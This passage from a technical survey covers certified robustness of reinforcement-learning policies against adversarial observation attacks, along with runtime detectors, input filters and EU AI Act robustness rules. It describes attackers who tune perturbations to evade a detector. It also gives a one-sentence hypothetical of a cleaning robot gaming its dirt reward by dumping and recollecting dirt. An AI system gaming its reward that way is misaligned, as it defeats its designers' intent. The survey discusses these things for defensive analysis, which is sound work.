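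When a return can take more than two values, the formula applies to each threshold separately. If a policy's return is always 0, 10 or 20, and it scores at least 10 in 95% of episodes and 20 in 80%, its average is 17.5. At $B = \sigma$ the two probabilities fall no lower than 74% and 44%, so the guaranteed average is 11.8.

No better bound is possible without assumptions about the game. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-step game in which the action depends on whether a single pixel exceeds a threshold. In that game, the attacker reduces the probability exactly to the bound. They assume that the attacker can alter each frame only when it first appears, though the altered frame then stays in the policy's memory.

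### Certified returns and what smoothing costs

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on cartpole, a task where a car must climb a hill, Freeway, and a version of Pong that ends after one point. They estimated each policy's bound from 10,000 noisy episodes, with 95% confidence. In cartpole and one-point Pong, the smoothed policy's certified return was higher than an undefended policy's return under an actual attack. This is a stronger result than a comparison of two attacked policies, because no attack within the budget could reverse it.

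The smoothed policies did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. An attacker can calculate how a smoothed policy behaves on average, but at each step the policy acts on a single random draw of noise that the attacker can't predict.

In a full game of Pong, the certificate became useless. The proof allows for a game in which one early perturbation ruins every later reward, but losing a point in Pong hardly affects the next one. If an attacker's perturbations have a total size of $\sigma$ within each of 25 points, their total size over the game is $\sqrt{25}\,\sigma = 5\sigma$. The formula then reduces a 95% chance to a guarantee of only 0.04%, even though the perturbations within any one point are no larger than before.

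More noise gives a larger certified budget, but only as long as the policy can still play. Wu and colleagues found that Freeway policies could tolerate noise of up to $\sigma = 1$, while noise of 0.01 to 0.03 suited almost all the Pong policies. Their search gave useful bounds on the return in Pong only for small attacks, but in Freeway the certified return equalled the return under projected gradient descent attacks over a wide range of attack sizes.

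Their comparison of training methods supports the view that robust training works. They used policies published by Zhang's and Oikarinen's teams, which had not been trained for smoothing. In Freeway, adding more noise barely improved the certificates of the standard policy but steadily improved those of SA-DDQN and RADIAL. RADIAL had the best certificates in Freeway, and the bound-trained SA-DDQN had the best in Pong. Some policies with the same return under attack had very different certificates, a difference that testing with attacks alone would have missed.

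*Breaking the Barrier* (2024) finds that earlier smoothed policies gave up too much return for their certificates, performing poorly without an attack, and that weak attacks had made them look more robust than they were. It proposes a stronger attack for smoothed policies and two training methods designed for smoothing, S-DQN and S-PPO. Under the strongest attack, S-DQN and S-PPO earned 2.52 and 1.80 times the returns of the best earlier smoothed policies, and 2.70 and 1.58 times those of the best robust policies without smoothing. If these averages cover the same tasks, the earlier smoothed policies were only about 7% better than the unsmoothed robust ones for DQN and about 12% worse for PPO, so most of the benefit came from the new training.

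### Bounds for a cautious user

A guaranteed average can still allow rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, a paper by Li, Panda and Xiang, therefore certifies a measure that gives bad episodes more weight:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

where $R$ is the return. Suppose one policy scores 10 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, and another always scores 6. The first has the higher average, 9 against 6. With $\beta = -0.6$, the first is worth only 3.8, while the second is still worth 6.

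The method builds on ReCePS, a 2024 framework by Mu and colleagues for certifying the average return. It samples noisy episodes without an attack and considers every distribution of episodes that differs from the unattacked one by no more than a fixed amount. This set includes distributions that no attacker could produce, but finding its worst member is a convex problem with only two unknowns. The bounds hold with 99% confidence against attackers whose total budget is measured in the $\ell_2$ norm or the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

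To decide how much the distributions may differ, Li, Panda and Xiang assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, on the grounds that an early perturbation affects everything that follows. That isn't enough, because an attacker might do more harm by waiting. However, the theorem by Kumar and colleagues seems to cover this case. It limits how far an adaptive attacker can change the probability of any event, and the measures of difference used here depend only on such probabilities.

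The $\ell_1$ version is also looser than it needs to be. With a budget equal to $\sigma$, it assumes the attacker can lower the probability of any event by 38 percentage points, so a policy that wins 95% of its games is guaranteed a win rate of only 57%. Any attack within an $\ell_1$ budget is also within an $\ell_2$ budget of the same size, so the formula by Kumar and colleagues applies and guarantees 74%.

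Li, Panda and Xiang also tested whether risk-averse training improves the certificates. It generally did in a simulated moon landing, cartpole and a machine-repair task, especially for larger budgets, and even when they certified the ordinary average. But too much risk aversion made the certificates worse. In the moon landing, the bounds improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then worsened at −0.8.

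In the repair task, a machine's wear rises from 0 towards 10. A repair costs 2, or 5 once wear reaches 9. Risk-averse policies repair the machine earlier. Li, Panda and Xiang suggest that this makes the decision less likely to change when an attacker falsifies the wear. But an attacker can still change the decision for a machine just past the new, lower threshold. Repairing early more likely helps because a missed repair does less harm at low wear, when the machine deteriorates slowly. By the same reasoning, WocaR-RL favours a route that stays away from the bomb.

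### Forbidden states

The formula by Kumar and colleagues works for any event, including "the policy never enters a forbidden state". Suppose a policy enters no forbidden state in 10,000 noisy episodes without an attack. With 95% confidence, it stays safe in at least 99.97% of such episodes, in at least 99.2% when an attacker has a budget of $\sigma$, and in at least 92% when the budget is $2\sigma$. Sampling episodes cannot prove that the probability of safety is exactly 1, so this method cannot guarantee that a policy never enters a forbidden state.

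CROP's search comes closer, because it follows every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause from a given starting state. If none of them reaches a forbidden state, the policy is safe when it starts there, apart from the small chance of sampling errors. The search would have to run without the shortcut that abandons branches with a high enough return, since one of those branches might reach a forbidden state later.

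### Comparing the assumptions

| Method | What it guarantees | Permitted attack | Confidence | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed bound, as for SA-DDQN | Same action | Every pixel by up to 1/255, at each step | Certain | Each state checked |
| CARRL | Lower bound on the estimated Q-value | A ball around each observation | Certain | Each state checked |
| CROP, single state | Same action by the smoothed policy | Euclidean radius, calculated for each state | $1-\alpha$ | Each state checked |
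| CROP, search | Lowest return | Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ at each step | $(1-\alpha)^N$ | One starting state, deterministic game |
| CROP, whole episode | Average or percentile of the return | Length $\varepsilon$ at each step, not adaptive | $1-\alpha$ | Episodes like those sampled |
| Policy smoothing | Average return, or probability of an event | Total length $B$, adaptive | 95% | Episodes like those sampled |
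| Risk-sensitive bound | Risk-averse value of the return | Total $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ budget, first observation only | 99% | One starting state |

For the methods that sample episodes, the game's randomness matters as much as the attacker's budget. Kumar and colleagues used a version of the Atari games that sometimes repeats the previous action at random. They point out that without this randomness, a policy could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen. Such a policy would have a perfect certificate against any perturbation but would fail as soon as the game started differently.

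The budgets aren't interchangeable either. An attacker who changes every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame by 1/255 adds a perturbation of length 0.33. Doing this for the roughly 100 steps of one-point Pong takes a total budget of 3.3. To keep a 95% chance of winning from falling below 50% against this attacker, policy smoothing would need noise of about $\sigma = 2$ on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would make the picture unrecognizable. SA-DDQN's certificates can cover this attack if every frame has one. But a total budget of 0.2 lets an attacker change a single pixel by 51 brightness steps, which policy smoothing covers and a certificate at 1/255 doesn't.

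## What may be claimed about the safety of a certified policy

Korkmaz concludes from the 2024 study that the spikier sensitivity of certified policies is "revealing the current problems of safety guarantees" and that certified training is "still producing misaligned" policies. The first conclusion could mean that the guarantees are false, or that they are true but cover less than the people who rely on them think.

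Disproving a guarantee requires a certified frame in which a perturbation inside the ball changes the action. Korkmaz reports no such case, and uneven sensitivity doesn't disprove the guarantee. The evidence does support the reading that a certificate at 1/255 leaves other weaknesses possible. Larger perturbations and brighter screens can defeat policies that are steady at 1/255, and the Q-values of these policies' second-best actions are unreliable.

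"Misaligned" usually describes a system that pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Maps of gradients can't show whether a policy does this. A Pong policy that loses points because of a perturbation has learned to win at Pong, but not reliably enough. Korkmaz may mean only that the policy's choices depend on patterns a person would consider irrelevant, which is plausible but applies to standard policies too. A certificate isn't evidence of alignment either. A cleaning robot rewarded for each gram of dirt it collects might learn to empty its bin onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. A perfect certificate would prove only that no small perturbation can make it stop doing this.

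### From a stable action to a safe system

Developers can make claims of very different strength about the same policy. The table orders them from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Claim | Evidence required | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| This action is stable in this state | A bound calculated for the installed network | Whether the action is a good one |
| Actions are stable in normal use | Certification rate, and the share of episodes with no uncertified state, in realistic conditions | States that the policy reaches only after an attack or in new conditions |
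| The return stays above a bound under attack | A proof over whole episodes, such as policy smoothing | Larger attacks, and harm that the reward doesn't measure |
| The system avoids forbidden states under attack | A search of every sequence an attacker could cause, or a statistical bound, with a model of how things move | Errors in the model, and dangers missing from the list |
| The system also copes with ordinary changes | Tests or proofs for lighting, wear, new objects and so on | Changes and combinations that nobody tried |
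| The system is safe in use | An analysis of hazards, tested fallbacks, monitoring and records from operation | A remaining risk that someone must judge acceptable |

Even the narrowest claim may fail after a small change to the network. Engineers often round a network's weights so that it runs faster on a robot's small computer. Suppose the original network's preferred action has a Q-value at least 0.001 higher than any other action's everywhere in the ball, and rounding shifts each Q-value by up to 0.002. The rounded network may then prefer a different action, so the engineers have to calculate the bound for the version they install.

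The broadest claim needs evidence from real use, because nobody can list every hazard in advance. To be 95% confident that a robot collides less than once in 10,000 hours on average, its developers need about 30,000 hours without a collision, which would take one robot more than three years of running day and night. If the developers then retrain the policy, those hours are not direct evidence about the new policy.

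A developer doesn't have to establish these claims in order. A robot whose policy has no certificate may still be safe if a separate laser scanner cuts power to the motors whenever something comes close. For that robot, a proof about the scanner and the brakes would be more useful than a proof about the policy.

### A certified robot in glare

Suppose a warehouse robot steers by an 84-by-84 greyscale image, and every frame its designers recorded has a certificate at 1/255, which is one step on the 8-bit scale. Sunlight then reflects off the floor and brightens a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from about 90 to 250. Only 6% of the pixels change, but each changes by about 160 steps, so the certificates for the recorded frames don't apply. If the camera adjusts its exposure to compensate, the rest of the image gets darker, probably by more than one step.

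The robot could repeat the bound calculation on each new frame as it drives, but the result might be misleading. Suppose the policy mistakes the bright patch for open floor and drives forward. If "forward" scores far above the other actions in that frame, the calculation can prove that no further change of up to 1/255 would alter the action. The certificate would be valid even if the robot were about to hit an object in the glare. Such a certificate helps only when the observed frame is within 1/255 of what the camera would have recorded without the disturbance.

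Enlarging the ball to 160 steps wouldn't solve the problem, because a ball that size around a picture of an empty aisle would contain pictures of the aisle with a person in it. A policy certified for the whole ball would have to act the same whether or not a person was there.

The designers could instead certify the policy against glare itself, which is a much smaller set of changes. Suppose the margin is 1, and each of the 7,056 pixels has a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who may change every pixel by 160/255 can lower the margin by up to 4.4. Glare of the same strength on 400 pixels can lower it by at most 0.25, so it can't change the action. For a deep network, the designers would have to divide the possible glare into small ranges and calculate a bound for each. A square patch of this size can be in 4,225 positions in the image. With 16 ranges of brightness, each frame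 would need 67,600 calculations, before allowing for other shapes.

Even that proof would show only that glare doesn't change the action. If a person is standing in the bright patch, the action should change, but the overexposed pixels may not show the person at all. During half a second of glare, a robot moving at one metre per second travels half a metre. Training can't recover information that the camera never recorded, so the robot needs another sensor, or a rule that makes it slow down when part of the image is overexposed.

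The designers could truthfully say that changing each pixel by up to one brightness step never alters the robot's action in the frames they recorded, but this wouldn't justify claiming that the robot is safe in sunlight.

### Detecting an attack while the policy runs

Some defences leave the policy unchanged and check its observations during use. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) proposes one that looks for traces that an attacker's search leaves in the policy's loss.

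For an observed frame $s_0$, let $a^*$ be the action that the policy prefers there, and let $J(s) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$. This loss is low where the policy strongly prefers $a^*$. The detector takes a small step $\eta$ away from the frame and compares the actual loss with the loss that the gradient predicts:

$$\mathcal{L}(s_0) = J(s_0+\eta) - \left[J(s_0) + \nabla J(s_0)\cdot\eta\right], \qquad \eta = \epsilon\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(s_0))}{\|\nabla J(s_0)\|_2}.$$

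If the loss is roughly quadratic near the frame, this difference is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^\top \nabla^2 J(s_0)\,\eta$, which measures how the loss curves along the step. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen leave out the factor of a half, which makes no difference once they have set the alarm threshold. The detector needs only one gradient and two evaluations of the policy per frame, so it can run during play.

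The curvature of the loss can reveal an attack because an attacker searches for a frame near the original where the loss for some wrong action is low. If the search ends at a local minimum, the loss can't curve sharply downwards there, since a small further change to the frame would then have lowered it. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen turn this into a lower bound on the curvature. Ordinary frames have no such bound, because training adjusts the network's weights and not the pixels. In the games they tested, their curvature statistic was negative in ordinary frames and clearly higher in attacked ones.

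The detector flags any frame where $\mathcal{L}$ is more than $t$ standard deviations from its mean, with both the mean and standard deviation measured during play without an attack. Suppose the mean is −0.08, the standard deviation is 0.01 and $t$ is 3. If the gradient predicts a loss of 0.60 and the actual loss is 0.52, $\mathcal{L}$ is −0.08 and the frame passes. If the actual loss is 0.59, $\mathcal{L}$ is −0.01 and the detector raises an alarm.

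The table gives the share of attacked frames that the detector caught with $t$ set to give false alarms in 1% of ordinary frames. In the last column, the attacker knows how the detector works.

| Game | Gradient-sign attack | Carlini-Wagner attack | Carlini-Wagner, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 0.997 | 0.910 | 0.650 |
| RoadRunner | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.849 |
| Alien | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.445 |
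| Seaquest | 0.995 | 0.723 | 0.381 |
| Boxing | 0.994 | 0.856 | 0.710 |
| Pong | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.712 |
| Robotank | 0.999 | 0.713 | 0.657 |

The informed attacker adds the detector's statistic to the quantity the attack minimises. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen searched widely for the best settings and let each attack run for up to 30,000 steps. They also tried a method that makes the network's outputs for the attacked frame match those for an ordinary frame with a different preferred action. This method reduced an older detector's success to less than 2%, but their detector still caught at least 86% of the attacked frames.

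Many published defences have not faced a test this serious. But the rates in the last column aren't guaranteed minimums. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only settings that reduced the attack's impact by at most 10%. They found that less detectable perturbations changed the action less often, so an attacker willing to lose more impact could presumably escape detection more often.

A false alarm rate of 1% is also high for a robot. At ten frames per second, the detector would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. The designers could make the robot stop only when three of the last five frames trigger the alarm. If errors in different frames were independent, this would reduce false stops to about one every three hours. A detector that catches 70% of attacked frames would then catch 84% of attacks within five frames, but one with the Seaquest detection rate of 38.1% would catch only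 29%. But neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors probably aren't independent, and false stops would be more common than this.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested the detector on policies trained with double DQN but not on certified policies, where it may need changes to work. The step $\eta$ gets longer as the gradient gets smaller. In two of the certified states compared earlier, the gradients were 0.045 and 9.5, so the step would be more than 200 times as long in the first state as in the second. A step that long may leave the region where the loss is roughly quadratic. If the statistic also varies more between ordinary frames, the alarm threshold has to be wider, so an attack could change the statistic more without setting off the alarm.

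The argument about curvature also depends on the attacker searching around each frame. The fixed perturbation that Tekgul and Marchal used to defeat SA-DDQN in Pong isn't a local minimum for any particular frame, and neither is glare. It isn't known whether the detector would detect either. The detector also doesn't determine what the robot should do after an alarm, so the designers still need a safe fallback.

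### Filtering the observation

Another approach is to clean up each observation before the policy sees it. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) combines three filters for a simulated car. The first adds a little random noise. The second is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs each observation, trained on 5,000 observations from normal driving. The third uses principal component analysis to keep only the main patterns of variation in the recorded data. The policy, an ordinary DQN, receives the average of the three filtered observations.

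They tested the combination over 100 episodes on a highway and 100 in which traffic merges.

| Condition | Highway reward | Highway collision rate | Merging reward | Merging collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no filter | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Attack, noise only | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| Attack, autoencoder only | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
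| Attack, principal components only | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| Attack, all three | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The combination did far better than any single filter and required no retraining of the policy. Mohan and colleagues suggest that each filter makes up for the others' failures. They didn't test pairs of filters, which could have shown which filters matter. They also didn't run the combination without an attack, so the results don't show how much it impairs normal driving. On the highway, the collision rate under attack was still three times the rate without an attack.

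The attack was also weak. Mohan and colleagues used only the one-step gradient-sign method and computed each perturbation for the policy alone, as if the attacker didn't know about the filters. An attacker who knew about them could also compute gradients through the autoencoder and the principal components, and average over the random noise. Athalye and colleagues defeated several defences of image classifiers by working around randomness and filters in this way. Each observation has only 25 numbers, so the results may not carry over to camera images. Mohan and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan to try stronger attacks.

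Putting such filters in front of a certified policy could even invalidate its certificate. If an autoencoder turns a change of 1/255 in the camera image into a change of 2/255 in its output, the policy's input falls outside the ball for which the proof holds. The designers would have to calculate the bound for the filters and the policy together.

### What laws and technical standards ask for

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets robustness requirements for "high-risk" systems in *Article 15*, available online from the European Commission. These systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their operating environment, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate,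 providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial examples.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in products under Annex I. One reason was a delay in preparing technical standards.

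Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to many robots. The same regulation moves machinery to separate sector rules and requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to them, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, notes that the harmonised standards for AI in machinery aren't available yet, but that the existing essential health and safety requirements still apply. The AI Act also works indirectly in civil aviation, where the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts rules.

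A certificate for a norm ball could help satisfy the part of Article 15 about adversarial examples, because it proves that one class of attack can't change the policy's action. It wouldn't help detect or respond to other attacks, but a run-time detector and a tested fallback would. It also wouldn't show resilience to faults in the environment, such as glare on a camera. Because Article 15 applies throughout the system's lifecycle, developers would need a new proof whenever they retrain the policy.

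The article sets no perturbation size or certification rate, so a developer can't comply just by reaching a number. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions. The article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make "appropriate" more precise.

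In 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical standard on proofs for neural networks, part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. It describes how to select and apply formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. The user models the system, states the requirement mathematically, then runs a method that gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Calculating a bound for SA-DDQN fits this procedure well, and a frame without a certificate is an inconclusive result unless an attack supplies a counterexample.

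But the standard provides a methodology, not a safety threshold, and it calls for more than balls around sampled frames. ISO/IEC define a network's domain as the set of its possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment. The 2022 draft gives the example of lighting, which can change naturally in a room where a device scans patients. For a robot, the attributes might be the light level, the position of the sun and the types of floor. Such a domain is too large to cover with small balls around individual frames. A ball of radius 1/255 contains at most three of the 256 brightness values for each pixel, so covering every possible 84-by-84 image would take more than $85^{7056}$ balls. Most of those images are noise that no camera would record, but there are still far too many realistic ones to check individually.

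The standard also distinguishes stability, how much a network's output stays the same when the input changes, from sensitivity, how much it varies. The draft adds that a network should respond when a change carries information. The published note states the reverse, apparently by mistake. A norm-ball certificate proves only stability, so a policy that drives forward whatever the camera records would get a perfect score.

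The standard also covers reachability, which is whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in a given environment. For the warehouse robot, these would be the states in which it touches a person. Ruling them out requires a model of movement as well as a bound on the network, as with Lechner and colleagues' robot.
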